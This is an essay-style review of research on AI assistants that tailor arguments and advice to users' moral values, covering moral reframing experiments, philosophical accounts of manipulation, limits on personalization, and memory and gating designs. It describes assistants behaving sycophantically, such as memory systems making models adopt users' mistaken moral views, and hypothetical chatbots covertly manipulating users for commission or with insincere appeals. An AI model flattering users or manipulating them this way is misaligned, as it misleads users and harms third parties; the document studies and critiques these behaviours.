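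Differences between the experiments could explain much of the disagreement. Age and party are weak guides to what a person values, so a message can match a reader's demographics and still miss their moral concerns. Readers may rate a tailored message as more persuasive without changing their opinions. A model's generic message may already be so persuasive that tailoring adds little. In a conversation, even a model without a profile adapts somewhat, because it can respond to what the person says.

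### When does a guess pay off, and for how many people?

Whether a persuader gains from using an uncertain profile depends on how often the profile is right. Let p be the chance that it is right, g the gain from a correct match and l the loss from a wrong one, both compared with a generic message. The average effect is

p·g − (1 − p)·l

and this is positive only if p is greater than l/(g + l). If a wrong guess costs as much as a right one gains, the persuader has to be right more than half the time. If it costs twice as much, the threshold is two thirds. A guess from self-reported ideology falls short of that even for authority, the foundation it predicts best, so in that case the persuader would do better with a generic message.

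In Caffier and colleagues' results, how accurate a profile must be to make arguments more persuasive depends heavily on the measure. Measured by donations in their second experiment, the gain from a correct profile was 2.6 points and the loss from a wrong one was 0.1, so using the profile would increase donations on average even if it were right only 4 percent of the time. Measured by ratings of GPT-4.5's posts, there was no gain, so using the profile would not help at any level of accuracy. Poor inference therefore gives users some protection, but they shouldn't count on it. That protection also disappears when users state their values themselves, which is otherwise the better way to build a profile.

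Small average effects can still matter when one system talks to many people. If personalization moves an extra 0.5 percent of users towards a conclusion, that is 50,000 people out of 10 million. The outcome may change by less than that, because political opponents can use the same technique and cancel part of the effect. In Caffier and colleagues' experiments, the charities competed for the same ten cents, so some of what a personalized post gained may have come from donations to the other charities rather than from money the participant would otherwise have kept.

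The case is different when a company builds the persuasion into an assistant that people already use for advice. Opponents can watch a television advertisement and answer it, but they can't see arguments made in millions of private conversations, each in different words. An average shift of half a point could also mean that a few people moved a long way. Experiments rarely have enough participants to identify those people, but a company with records of its users' conversations might be able to.

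### Persuaded, but less willing to compromise

Moral arguments may also change how far people see their view as a matter of right and wrong. *Moral frames are persuasive and moralize attitudes* (Kodapanakkal, Brandt and colleagues, 2022) tested arguments against two technologies, crime surveillance and hiring algorithms. In three experiments with 2,151, 1,590 and 1,015 Americans, some participants read only a neutral description of the technology, while others also read a moral argument (for example, that hiring algorithms are biased and harmful) or a practical one (that they are expensive and inefficient). Participants then said how much they supported the technology and how closely their position was tied to their beliefs about right and wrong.

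Both the moral and the practical argument persuaded people. But the moral argument led them to see the issue more as a question of right and wrong, while the practical argument led them to see it less that way. In the third experiment, people who had read the moral argument were also less willing to compromise, as measured by questions about a political candidate and a manager and by a game with money at stake. Kodapanakkal and colleagues compare compromising on a strong moral conviction to compromising on the answer to 2 + 2.

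The researchers assigned the arguments at random, so the experiments show an effect of moral arguments in general, not of arguments matched to the reader. A matched argument might moralize more, because it connects the issue to something the reader already cares about. At worst, it might also make people more hostile to their opponents, but there is some evidence against this. *Green and Good* also measured anger and contempt towards people on the other side of the climate issue, and matched messages did not increase them overall. The fairness message did make conservatives less willing to have such people as friends or colleagues, but it made extreme liberals more willing, which the researchers had not predicted.

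With an assistant, the problem may be habitual moral framing more than any single campaign. Many questions people ask are partly practical. Someone deciding whether to sell the family farm needs to think about debts and interest rates as well as tradition. An assistant that always puts the question in the user's moral terms might give persuasive advice but make a family quarrel harder to resolve, because the user may come to see a sister who wants to sell as disloyal rather than mistaken about the finances. Nobody has tested this with a personalized assistant, and the experiments on compromise concerned public policy, not families.

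### Three accounts of manipulation

An argument's persuasiveness does not determine whether it is manipulative, since good teachers also influence people and attempts at manipulation can fail. Philosophers disagree about what makes an argument manipulative, and three of their answers are especially relevant to personalized assistants.

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum hold that manipulation is hidden influence, in which the manipulator covertly exploits a weakness in how someone makes decisions. Their account explains why people feel used when they find out. It also fits assistants that infer a user's moral profile, since the user may not know that the profile exists. But the account seems to leave out some cases of manipulation. A father who tells his daughter that it will kill him if she moves abroad hides nothing, and most people would still call this manipulation.

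Another common idea is that manipulation bypasses a person's judgement. Taken literally, this excludes too much, because even a manipulative value-matched argument gives people something to think about. Robert Noggle more precisely describes a manipulator as trying to get someone to make a mistake, by believing, wanting or feeling something that does not fit the situation. The father, for example, wants his daughter to feel more guilt than her move deserves. But this account needs a standard for what counts as a mistake. There is one for facts, but it is hard to say how much weight a person ought to give to loyalty, and a good argument may properly change that weight.

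Michael Klenk argues that manipulation does not have to be hidden. On his account, manipulators are indifferent to whether their influence helps the other person see good reasons. They choose a method because it works, and would use a bad reason if it worked better. An honest persuader may also want to succeed, but will not use an argument they think is bad.

This last account needs some adjustment for a language model, because it is unclear whether a model cares about anything. One can instead ask how the developer selects the model's arguments. If training rewards whatever changes users' minds and nothing in the process checks whether the reasons are sound, the system is indifferent in the relevant sense, whatever its developers intended. This concern has some empirical support, since Hackenburg and colleagues found that the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their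 claims less accurate.

### Three cases

A user might tell her assistant that loyalty matters most to her, then ask why her employer expects staff to report false expense claims, which seems to her like informing on friends. The assistant might reply that, because she values loyalty, it will explain the rule in those terms: colleagues share one travel budget and trust each other not to take more than they need. It might add that the rule can also damage friendships, and that some people reject it for that reason.

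In the second case, a budgeting app has inferred from a man's messages that he puts his family first. He asks how to save for a holiday. The assistant remarks that people who love their families protect them before spending money on themselves, and recommends an expensive life insurance policy. It doesn't mention the profile or the commission the company will earn.

The third case is an insincere appeal. A campaign's staff support universal health care because they think it is fair, but their chatbot tells conservatives that uninsured people leave the country unclean and full of disease, the purity argument that Feinberg and Willer tested. The staff find this way of talking about poor people repellent, but they use it because it works.

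| | Is the influence hidden? | Does it aim at a mistake? | Is it indifferent to reasons? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosed explanation | No | No, if the reasons are true | No |
| Covert sales pitch | Yes | Yes, guilt that doesn't fit the situation | Yes |
| Insincere appeal | Partly, since the argument is open but the motive is not | Partly, since disease does spread but disgust at the uninsured is misplaced | Yes, if the staff look only at what works |

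The accounts agree about the first two cases. The explanation fits the user's values as closely as the sales pitch does, so the fit can't be what makes the pitch manipulative. Park and colleagues' participants often chose an adviser who used their values to argue against the decision they were expected to make. Since people ask for such arguments, it would be odd to call them manipulation.

Disclosure makes less difference than the table may suggest. Suppose the budgeting app adds a line saying that it personalizes its advice. The man still wouldn't know about the commission and would still feel that a good father buys the policy. To help him judge the advice, the app would have to disclose what it assumed about him and who profits.

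People disagree more about the third case. One defence is that an argument can be good whoever makes it. If a conservative values purity and universal health care does prevent disease, he has a reason to support it, and the campaign shouldn't withhold that reason because its staff are moved by others. An atheist can, without deceiving anyone, point out to a Christian that the Bible commands care for strangers.

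This defence works when the speaker thinks the argument is sound on the listener's own terms and doesn't pretend to share his values. The atheist, for example, can say openly that she is an atheist. The defence works less well for the health care campaign because, besides applying the listener's values to a new question, the campaign encourages him to see uninsured people as dirty, which its own staff think is wrong. Staff who cared about giving him reasons could have appealed to purity in another way, perhaps by describing clean hospitals and safe water as things a decent country maintains for everyone.

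Evidence about how reframing works can help separate such cases. In the experiment on military spending, liberals became more supportive largely because the article persuaded them that the military reduces inequality, a claim about the world that they could check. In the environmental experiment, disgust produced part of the effect. Disgust at dirty drinking water may be appropriate, but that is harder to check, and people can feel disgust at other people as easily as at water. In their 2015 article, Feinberg and Willer suggest that people may not scrutinize moral arguments closely because moral reactions are so quick and emotional.

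Of the three accounts, indifference to reasons seems the most useful for judging assistants. It covers open guilt-tripping, doesn't require anyone to know how much weight loyalty deserves, and focuses on how the system chooses its arguments. But an outsider can't detect indifference from one conversation, which is also a problem for legal bans on manipulation. A system that would have used an unsound argument can give the same sound argument as a careful system. To detect the difference, someone would have to test whether the assistant still makes an argument after learning that it is false.

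### Integrity, and the hope of mutual understanding

People who try moral reframing often feel uneasy about it. In *Willingness to Use Moral Reframing*, Isiminger and Giner-Sorolla (2024) asked 249 American liberals to choose a message that would persuade conservatives to protect the environment. Most (73 percent) chose the one that appealed to conservative values, because they expected it to work. Those who refused said they needed to stay true to their own beliefs. Whichever message they chose, participants generally felt the one based on liberal values had more integrity. Feinberg and Willer (2015) found a similar reluctance. Among people who thought the reframed article would be more persuasive, 20 percent of liberals and 6 percent of conservatives would not send it.

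This unease restrains people, though it doesn't prove that reframing is wrong, since people may also feel uncomfortable speaking a foreign language in front of native speakers. Someone who has to put their name to an argument has a reason to ask whether they can endorse it, and a minority decide that they can't. An assistant has no reputation for sincerity among the sender's friends, and when it writes the argument, the sender no longer has to find the words. Delegation could therefore remove the hesitation as well as the effort, though no experiment described here has tested this.

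The main defence of reframing is that it helps opponents understand each other. *Moral Reframing* (Selterman, Welker and Duong, 2025) treats it as a skill to teach. Learners worked through an educational application about complex ethical issues, and the researchers then assessed how well they could reframe an argument. The aim was to make communication more empathetic as well as more effective. Reframing plausibly does improve understanding, because a liberal can't write a convincing argument from loyalty without asking what loyalty means to people who prize it. Many participants in the 2015 study apparently hadn't asked such questions, since their arguments contradicted their readers' values.

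But most of that benefit goes to the person who works out the argument. A liberal who has an assistant write it may win over a conservative colleague and learn nothing about him. The colleague may mistakenly conclude that liberals support same-sex marriage out of patriotism. He would learn more if the assistant told him that most supporters care about equal treatment, and then explained why someone who puts loyalty first might reach the same conclusion. But that version would no longer give the impression that the speaker belongs to his group, which may be part of why reframing persuades.

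## Where should adaptation to a user's morality stop?

Nearly everyone who writes about personalization wants to limit how far an assistant adapts to its user's morality, but they disagree about where the limit lies. Some would let an assistant change its wording and emphasis but never the facts it presents. Others would also let it change its recommendations on questions where reasonable people disagree. Some draw the line at harm to third parties, and others leave the decision to the user. These views overlap, and an assistant could follow several at once.

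### Who sets the bounds?

*The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2024) lists what personalization could do for individuals and society, then proposes a way to limit it. The paper is a revision of their earlier preprint, *Personalisation within bounds*.

| | Benefits | Risks |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals | Efficiency, usefulness, respect for values, autonomy, empathy and companionship | Effort, dependency, bias reinforcement, profiling, treating the model as a person, loss of privacy |
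| Society | Inclusion and accessibility, diversity and representation, wider participation, labour productivity | Unequal access, polarization, malicious use, job losses, environmental harm |

Many of the benefits and risks have the same cause. An assistant that reasons from a user's own ethical beliefs respects her values, but it may also confirm her biases. Profiling can also be crude. The preprint describes a system that took "I miss my mum" as a sign that the speaker values benevolence, and a remark about forcing a daughter to sleep in her own bed as a sign of valuing power and conformity.

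The proposal has three tiers, and no tier may override the one above it. At the top, the law forbids some content, such as incitement to genocide. Within the law, each company sets its own limits on risky or contested content, so one developer may allow "anti-woke" jokes and another may not. Users can personalize whatever is left, such as the style or reading level of the answers.

This settles who decides, but gives much less guidance on what they should decide. The company would mostly decide how an assistant advises a user about a friend's false expense claims, and Kirk and colleagues expect it to follow its business ethics, community norms, strategic priorities or profit motives. They briefly suggest how philosophers might guide the company, but leave the details to future work. For example, Kant might allow personalization on principles that everyone could adopt, and Rawls might allow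 it as long as society stays stable.

Later proposals mostly keep the tiers but differ on what belongs in them. *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (2026) places local norms between a universal floor and the individual user. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* holds that universal safety constraints make the dangers of personalization manageable. However, experiments in *When Personalization Meets Reality* (2025) suggest that optimizing a model for individual preferences can make it less safe, so developers can't assume that a limit built into the original model will still hold after personalization.

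### Wording and emphasis, but not facts

The case for keeping facts fixed is that they don't depend on what the user values. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, add that people say they want accuracy but often reward whatever feels right at the time. So a user's approval of a flattering answer is poor evidence that she wanted the facts distorted. Kazeev and Phan also rule out lies that help the user, such as overstating how well a treatment works so that a patient keeps taking it. They let an assistant choose, as an honest doctor would, how to frame information, what to emphasize and when to raise it.

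An assistant can still mislead a user through what it emphasizes. It could truthfully tell a loyal user that some firms settle small false claims quietly, but leave out that a witness who says nothing may face discipline. This answer would fail Kazeev and Phan's definition of honesty, which excludes answers that are strategically incomplete to win approval. An assistant would therefore have to include any fact that could change the decision, whatever the user's moral profile, and adapt only the order and the amount of detail.

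A rule that let an assistant adapt only its language to a user's morality would be too strict. Kazeev and Phan call it incompetent, not principled, to ignore a culture's reliance on family in old age or to give career advice that assumes everyone puts the individual first. Under such a rule, a woman who thinks she owes her parents daily care would get tactfully worded advice based on someone else's priorities.

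### Recommendations where reasonable people disagree

Kazeev and Phan would let recommendations vary with the user's values only on legitimate trade-offs. A trade-off is legitimate if no external benchmark makes one side plainly correct and an assistant can serve either side while remaining accurate, competent, honest and lawful. The trade-off between growth and conservation meets both conditions, but arranging a job through a bribe does not, even where most people consider it normal.

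One objection is that these four requirements are themselves a product of Western thought. Kazeev and Phan reply that each can be checked against something other than opinion: accuracy against reality, competence against outcomes, honesty against what the model itself represents as likely, and lawfulness against how predictably rules apply. This reply is convincing for accuracy but weaker for lawfulness. Some moral outlooks dispute that impersonal rules should override personal ties, and a benchmark of how impersonally a society applies its rules can't show that those outlooks are wrong.

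The test may also exclude less than Kazeev and Phan want. They object to assistants that endorse hitting children, which about 30 percent of adults worldwide think is necessary for a proper upbringing. Hitting children at home is lawful in over 130 jurisdictions, so the objection has to rest on evidence that it harms them. That evidence counters the belief that hitting does no harm, but a parent can accept the harm and still think obedience matters more.

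People disagree about what they owe a friend who has done wrong. Participants in *In a moral dilemma, choose the one you love* (2017) judged someone who favoured the people close to them to be more moral than someone who acted impartially. *What we would (but shouldn't) do for those we love* (2021) separates what people would do from what they think is right, and its title suggests the two differ.

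People from different cultures also disagree, even about what loyalty requires. Baldwin, Berg and colleagues (2024), in *Culture Shapes Moral Reasoning About Close Others*, asked 361 Americans and 336 Japanese people to imagine seeing someone they knew commit a crime and then being questioned by a police officer. Participants rated from 1 to 6 how likely they were to protect the offender.

| | Someone close | Someone distant |
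|---|---|---|
| Americans | 4.51 | 3.45 |
| Japanese | 3.56 | 3.15 |

Americans were more likely to think it loyal to deny having seen the crime, and Japanese participants were more likely to think it loyal to report it. This makes it even less clear which recommendation a high loyalty score supports. A low score isn't much help either, since Baldwin and colleagues note that in earlier American experiments people protected those close to them more than they protected others, whatever their moral foundations.

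It is also unclear who decides which views are reasonable. One option is to exclude only views outside the Overton window, the range of opinions that public debate currently treats as acceptable. But that range depends on what people tolerate rather than what they can justify, and in some slave-owning societies it would have excluded abolitionism.

### People outside the conversation

*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) argues that there must be limits on what users can get an assistant to do to other people. It notes that several writers draw on John Stuart Mill's harm principle, which would roughly let people use AI as they like unless they harm others with it. The principle works for clear cases, such as the tenant who plans a campaign of fake reviews against a landlord.

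The harm principle works less well for the friend at work, because someone loses something whatever the assistant advises. The friend may lose her job if she is reported, while silence costs the employer money and is unfair to colleagues who file honest claims. To apply the principle, an assistant needs a view about which losses are wrongs. Most people would say that the fraud wrongs the employer, and that the friend is not wronged if she loses her job over it. That is a moral judgement, so the principle is not neutral between moral profiles. A user who puts loyalty first, for example, may think the friend is wronged too if a confidant turns her in without warning.

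Third parties also have an interest in what the assistant records. Poole and Jahanbakhsh regard informed, revocable consent as a precondition for using value profiles responsibly, but only the user gives it. *An assessment of the Commission's Proposal on Privacy and Electronic Communications* (2025) describes a similar gap in email, where Alice and Bob both allow their provider to analyse their messages, and Alice writes to Bob about Carol, who has not consented. Similarly, a user asking for advice about a friend might tell the assistant that the friend has committed fraud. If software copies this into a memory profile, the friend has no chance to object.

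### Leaving it to the user

Joshi (2024), in *For Personalized AI, How Agreeable Is Too Agreeable?*, concludes that users will have to decide how much an assistant should challenge them, largely because nobody else is well placed to decide. Companies may lose money by making assistants less agreeable. Governments that required a variety of viewpoints would restrict free speech and struggle to enforce the rule. It is hard to hold the assistant alone responsible for a conversation it creates with the user, and inspecting these intimate conversations would invade privacy. Joshi still wants minimum legal standards and tools that let users ask for more diverse viewpoints.

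Choices that users make in advance are a better guide than their reactions in the moment, when they tend to give flattery higher ratings. Those ratings would miss the preference of someone who, on a calm day, chose a setting that asks the assistant to tell her when she is being unfair.

A user's choice carries less weight when other people could be harmed. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) suggests that a general assistant should follow the normative ideal of an assistant rather than one person's preferences. Accountants similarly serve their clients' goals, but a client can't decide what counts as honest accounting. This ideal is harder to apply to AI because people are still arguing about what a good AI assistant would do, whereas accountancy has had a long time to settle its standards.

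### Stated, acted on or aspired to?

Even where adaptation is legitimate, the question remains which of the user's values an assistant should follow. Lang (2025), in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, calls this the anchoring problem. The assistant can keep to the values the user started with (dropping anchor) or follow whatever values or aspirations the user has now (chasing the horizon).

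Lang imagines an assistant with two models of the user, one of the person she is and one of the person she wants to be. Its advice aims to bring the first closer to the second. Suppose she wants to be a vegetarian but has lapsed, and a generous host offers her a meat dish. The assistant reminds her of her aspiration, and she replies that this isn't who she is. There are three possible explanations:

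- The profile was wrong from the start, so the assistant should correct it.
- Her values have changed, so the assistant should update it.
- She is giving in to temptation and disowning her values to excuse it, so the assistant should not simply take her word for it.

No fixed speed of updating handles all three. Suppose each conversation moves the profile a fraction λ of the way towards whatever she expresses in it. If λ is 0.5, one lapse moves the profile halfway to that of a contented meat-eater. If λ is 0.1, a lapse moves it only a tenth of the way, but after a real change of heart the profile needs seven conversations to get halfway to her new views.

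*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) focuses more on the risk of updating too slowly than too quickly. A system that learns only from a user's past preferences doesn't account for who she may become, and could keep her from experiences that would change her. The paper suggests rapid updates as a partial remedy, but these would also make the assistant quicker to accept her excuses.

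Lang proposes co-reasoning, in which the assistant points out mismatches between what the user says, does and hopes for, explains its doubts, and asks for the user's reasons. An abrupt, large and unexplained change needs more justification than a small one with a clear motive. If the matter remains unclear, the assistant leaves the profile unchanged for now. The user decides what to do.

By default, the assistant supports the values a user has endorsed on reflection, but there are exceptions. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn helps Jim escape from slavery even though he believes this is wrong. He acts better than the values he would have stated, and an assistant that held him to those values would have urged him to turn Jim in.

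Lang worries about value hijacking, in which an assistant shapes the values it claims to describe. If a user believes the assistant knows her better than she knows herself, she may accept a false description of her values and then change to fit it. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025) similarly warns that interacting with AI may cause people to drift away from their own ideals. Lang expects the risk to be highest for people who are isolated, are impressionable or consult the assistant constantly. The proposed safeguards are that the user takes part in the reasoning and that the assistant influences her as little as possible unless she chooses otherwise.

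Under this proposal, the user decides how to act, but the assistant can refuse to revise its model of her until she gives adequate reasons. This protects her from her own excuses, but she has to argue with software about what she values. Because inferred profiles are so often wrong, a right to delete an entry without giving reasons seems more important for now than protection from self-deception.

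### A man who says honesty comes first

Suppose a man has told his assistant that honesty comes before everything else. He has since asked it to help him blame a supplier for his own delay and to invent a deadline to get him out of a family dinner. Now his brother has asked for his opinion of a business plan. The man thinks the plan is hopeless, and he asks the assistant to draft a reply.

The assistant will write a frank reply if it follows what the user says he values, but a kind evasion if it follows how he acts. He may also aspire to something different from both, such as being a better brother. Under co-reasoning, the assistant would mention the mismatch and ask what he wants this time.

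He might answer that he never meant small courtesies, in which case the profile was too crude. He might say that he has cared more about keeping the peace since their father died, which would be a real change. Or he might dread the conversation and give one of these answers as an excuse. Lang suggests that feeling one has betrayed oneself points to weakness of will, while feeling estranged from an old value points to real change, but accepts that neither sign is conclusive. The assistant would have only his typed account of his feelings. It might also accept any excuse, since a chatbot can give in to a user within a single conversation.

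The assistant's record of his behaviour is also skewed towards evasions, because he doesn't need help to be honest. If the assistant confronts him with them, he may conclude that he is less honest than he is, which would be a small case of value hijacking. Behaviour also doesn't reveal what someone "really" values. The British Psychological Society describes experiments in which people were reluctant to punish relatives for crimes but still seemed to understand that the crimes were wrong.

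The way the assistant asks may also affect the answer. An article for SPSP, an association of social psychologists, reports that people were more willing to tell the police the truth about a friend's crime when they thought about the situation in the third person, using their own name. A question about what an honest brother would do might therefore get a franker answer than one about how he feels. Asking is still better than guessing here, because it takes him one reply and he may realize that he can be frank about the plan and gentle about his brother's hopes.

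### Describing values and justifying them

A more basic objection is that a moral profile describes what someone cares about, not what is right. A man may score high on purity partly because his neighbours' way of life disgusts him, but his disgust gives nobody a reason to treat them worse. Kim and Donaldson (2018), in *Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish systems that copy people's values from systems anchored in normative concepts, which concern what is worth valuing. They consider the second kind more promising. *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* likewise recommends against calling preferences "human values" without justifying the step from one to the other.

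Lang replies that a personalized adviser tells the user what she would tell herself if she were more like the person she wants to be, and that it doesn't have to say what is right. The statement "if loyalty comes first for you, you will probably want to talk to her before you report her" can be true whether or not loyalty should come first. Doctors do something similar when they respect an adult Jehovah's Witness's decision and plan an operation without a blood transfusion, though they don't share the belief behind it.

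That comparison also shows that the reply fails when other people bear the main risk. An adult patient who refuses a transfusion mainly risks her own life, but when parents refuse one for their child, doctors will often ask a court to let them give it. Similarly, colleagues who lose out because someone kept quiet about fraud have no reason to accept the advice she was given just because it fit her values.

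The user also has to notice the "if" in the reply. Someone who asks what she should do may hear only "you should". Poole and Jahanbakhsh's instruction not to name the values in the reply removes the words that would make the advice conditional.

Lang considers a user with repugnant values, such as an aspiring eugenicist who favours forced sterilization. One could accept such cases as a drawback of the technology or filter out extreme views. Lang prefers to rely on honest self-examination, which should tend to weaken bad values. This prediction is hopeful, and it depends on the assistant actually challenging its user. In the experiments with agreeable chatbots, users' political attitudes became more extreme.

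### Four answers about the friend at work

The employer and the honest colleagues are not in the conversation, so the positions differ most in how they treat them.

| Where adaptation stops | What the assistant does | What this means for the employer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| At wording and emphasis | Gives every user the same recommendation, explained in terms of fairness or loyalty | Their treatment doesn't depend on who finds out, but the recommendation may be wrong for everyone |
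| Where reasonable people stop disagreeing | Advises one user to report and another to talk to the friend privately, with the same facts for both | Their protection depends on the witness's values |
| At harm to others | Recommends nothing that lets the fraud continue, and refuses to help hide it | They get the most protection |
| Where the user chooses | Follows the profile and settings the user has picked | They get only what the user decides to give them |

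Their protection arguably already depends on the witness. *Moral Judgment as Categorization (MJAC)* uses almost the same example and predicts that people will judge a close friend who exaggerates expense claims more leniently than a colleague who does so. In six studies reviewed in *Snitches Get Stitches and End Up in Ditches*, people were less willing to report wrongdoers they were close to. But an adapted assistant adds to this by telling a user who felt uneasy about keeping quiet that her values support it.

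The most defensible answer combines these limits. Both users should hear the same facts, including the risk to themselves. The recommendation can vary as long as the assistant could openly explain its reasons to the colleagues. For example, it could say that the friend deserves a chance to repay the money before anyone reports her, and many colleagues would accept this even if they would have acted differently. But it could hardly justify staying silent out of loyalty while the false claims continue. The user's loyalty can therefore affect who hears first and how long the friend gets to put things right, but the fraud must stop either way.

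If an employer provides the assistant, it may be able to read the conversation, so a user who types in her friend's name may already have reported the friend without meaning to. The assistant should tell the user who can read the conversation before it gives any advice.

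## Which designs keep the benefits and reduce the risks?

Developers can limit the risks of a moral profile when the assistant builds the profile, decides whether to use it, or writes the answer, or they can do so during training. No design addresses all four risks, and researchers have tested only a few designs on moral questions.

| Design | Main risk it addresses | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
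| Ask users about their values | Stereotyping | Stated profiles tested for fit, but not against inferred ones |
| Let users see, correct and delete the profile | Stereotyping, manipulation | Proposed, with only indirect evidence |
| Keep the assistant's objections in memory | Excessive agreement | Tested, including on moral dilemmas |
| Withhold the profile from some questions (gating) | Excessive agreement | Tested for memories in general, not for moral profiles |
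| Answer as if the user were unknown (self-blinding) | Excessive agreement, stereotyping | Tested on two models, without stored profiles |
| Set out several moral positions | Moral echo chambers | Tested for the range of values covered, not for effects on users |
| Reward warranted disagreement in training | Excessive agreement | Proposed, with one related experiment |
| Tell users when an answer is tailored | Manipulation | Proposed, not tested |

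### Asking instead of inferring

The most direct way to protect users from stereotyping is to ask them what they value. Poole and Jahanbakhsh used a 57-item questionnaire, which is long for someone who wants help with one decision. An assistant could instead ask a single question when the need arises, such as whether it matters more to the user that her friend gets a chance to explain or that the same rule applies to everyone. The assistant couldn't determine this from a loyalty score alone. Poole and Jahanbakhsh note that their method would also work with values that individuals or communities name themselves, so users wouldn't be limited to a list written by psychologists.

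People find it more acceptable for an assistant to ask about their values than to infer them, and stated profiles improved the fit of answers while demographics did not. But none of the experiments described here gave the same users advice based on both a stated profile and an inferred one, so the size of the advantage is unknown. Asking also does little to reduce excessive agreement, since a model can still defer too much to a value the user really holds.

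An assistant that asks users about their preferences may still add its own guesses. *Reglos* (2026) describes a memory system for personal assistants whose prompt tells the model not to assume preferences from demographics or stereotypes. Such instructions may not work reliably. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, gave GPT-4.1 and a small Qwen model 65 yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan. Stating the person's race and gender shifted GPT-4.1's answers by an average of 3.85 on the log-odds scale. Telling it to ignore race and gender reduced its average bias towards particular groups, but its individual answers moved further from those it gave without the information, to a distance of 4.64. Leaving a user's age or political party out of the prompt is safer than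 asking the model to disregard it.

### Letting users see and correct the profile

Letting users read their profile gives them a chance to catch errors. The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, recommends in *"Personality vs. Personalization" in AI Systems* that developers tell users about personalization, ask for their consent in advance, and let them withdraw consent and delete memories. The paper reports no tests of these measures.

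Corrections probably help if users make them. In an experiment with simulated users, described below, a memory system led the model to adopt the user's mistaken moral view in 42.1 percent of cases when the user had kept that view despite criticism, but in only 6.9 percent when the user had taken it back. But the users who took it back did so in conversation, not by editing a stored profile.

There is little evidence on whether real users would edit their profiles. The closest comes from a study by Jain and colleagues, in which 38 students shared two weeks of chatbot conversations and could delete any exchange they wanted to keep out of the study. Only 6 did so, removing 14 of roughly 3,400 queries. This is weak evidence about profile editing, because people who volunteer their conversations for research may have little to hide, and the students were not looking at conclusions about themselves.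 Users might be more likely to correct a sentence such as "puts loyalty to friends above rules" than to delete an old question. Still, developers can't assume that users will correct errors just because a settings page lets them.

A system may also keep information that the user has asked it to forget. The prompt in *Reglos* lists these items with an instruction never to rely on them, so they stay in the model's input and can still affect its answers unless it follows the instruction. The Future of Privacy Forum recommends testing whether information has been deleted or only temporarily suppressed, and warns that a chatbot may wrongly tell the user that it has carried out a request. Deleting an entry from a moral profile should also delete anything the software has inferred from it.

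### Keeping the assistant's objections in memory

*Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest test of how to personalize without sycophancy on moral questions. The researchers took 200 everyday dilemmas on which crowd workers largely agreed about the right action. For each one, a simulated user talked to an assistant and defended a norm that would justify the wrong action. A model later chose between the two actions, given different records of that conversation. The researchers measured sycophancy as the share of questions the model got right without a record but answered the user's way with one. They ran the same test with science and medical questions.

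| What GPT-5.2 received | Sycophancy on moral dilemmas | Sycophancy on science and medicine |
|---|---|---|
| The whole conversation | 5.7% | 1.1% |
| Memories from Zep | 18.1% | 3.7% |
| Memories from MemOS | 34.3% | 2.6% |
| Memories from Mem0 | 41.2% | 3.5% |

Zep, MemOS and Mem0 are commercial memory systems. On the moral dilemmas, Mem0 added an average of only 47 tokens, yet these had far more influence than the full conversation. Bensal and colleagues attribute much of the problem to extraction, the step that turns a conversation into short notes. Extraction tends to keep the user's claims and drop the assistant's replies. In the case of the friend at work, the note might read "believes friends never report each other" and omit the objection that this harms honest colleagues.

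They then tried three repairs on Mem0 and checked each against a separate test of how well the system remembers facts from long conversations.

| Version of Mem0 | Sycophancy on moral dilemmas | Memory test |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 41.0% | 73.6% |
| Warning that memories may be mere opinions | 26.5% | 72.6% |
| Assistant's replies included in extraction | 20.3% | 75.2% |
| Prose summary of both sides instead of notes | 12.8% | 75.7% |

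The summary removed more than two thirds of the sycophancy without reducing recall, so at least part of the conflict between memory and independence comes from poor engineering. Neither of the two better fixes is ready for a product, though. Including the assistant's replies often led Mem0 to record the assistant's objection as the user's own opinion, which would corrupt a moral profile. The summaries had no way to reconcile new information with old, so they would probably get worse as conversations accumulate.

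The dilemmas had widely accepted answers, so it was easy to count deference to the user as an error. On questions that divide reasonable people, good personalization may require following the user's norm. When the user was right, the same notes corrected 72 to 87 percent of the models' wrong moral answers. A memory system gives the user's moral view great weight whether the user is right or wrong, so what it records is important.

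### Gating: when should the assistant see the profile?

A gate is a step that decides, for each question, whether the model receives the profile. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest withholding profiles from questions that call for factual correction or warranted disagreement, because a matching profile made models agree too readily, but they did not test a gate. Poole and Jahanbakhsh built a simple gate in which the model answers without the profile if a classifier finds none of the 19 values relevant to the question. Their test dilemmas all involved conflicts between values, so the results provide little evidence of whether the gate withholds the profile when it should.

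*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested two filters on stored memories in general. The first converts the question and each memory into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and lets a memory through only if its list is similar enough to the question's. The second uses a language model to pick the memories to pass on. The table gives average failure rates.

| Filter | Agrees with a stored belief when it shouldn't | Uses an irrelevant memory | Fails to use a helpful memory |
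|---|---|---|---|
| No similarity required | 88% | 50% | 20% |
| High similarity required | 14% | 0% | 97% |
| Language model selects | Almost unchanged | 31% | 27% |

The strict numerical filter reduced agreement by blocking nearly all memories, including those the user would have wanted the assistant to keep. The language model filter kept most of the useful memories but did not reduce agreement. A likely reason is that both filters select for relevance, and a user's mistaken belief about a subject is highly relevant to questions about it.

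Pulipaka and colleagues searched for combinations of memories and questions that make models fail, so their failure rates are not estimates for ordinary use. For the two kinds of misuse, they also counted a case as a failure if one of three answers failed. The trade-off may not be inevitable, since across 18 models the ability to use helpful memories was only weakly related to sycophancy. Among five prompts, one optimized by an automatic method struck the best balance. It tells the model to sort memories by relevance and never to treat the user's beliefs as facts.

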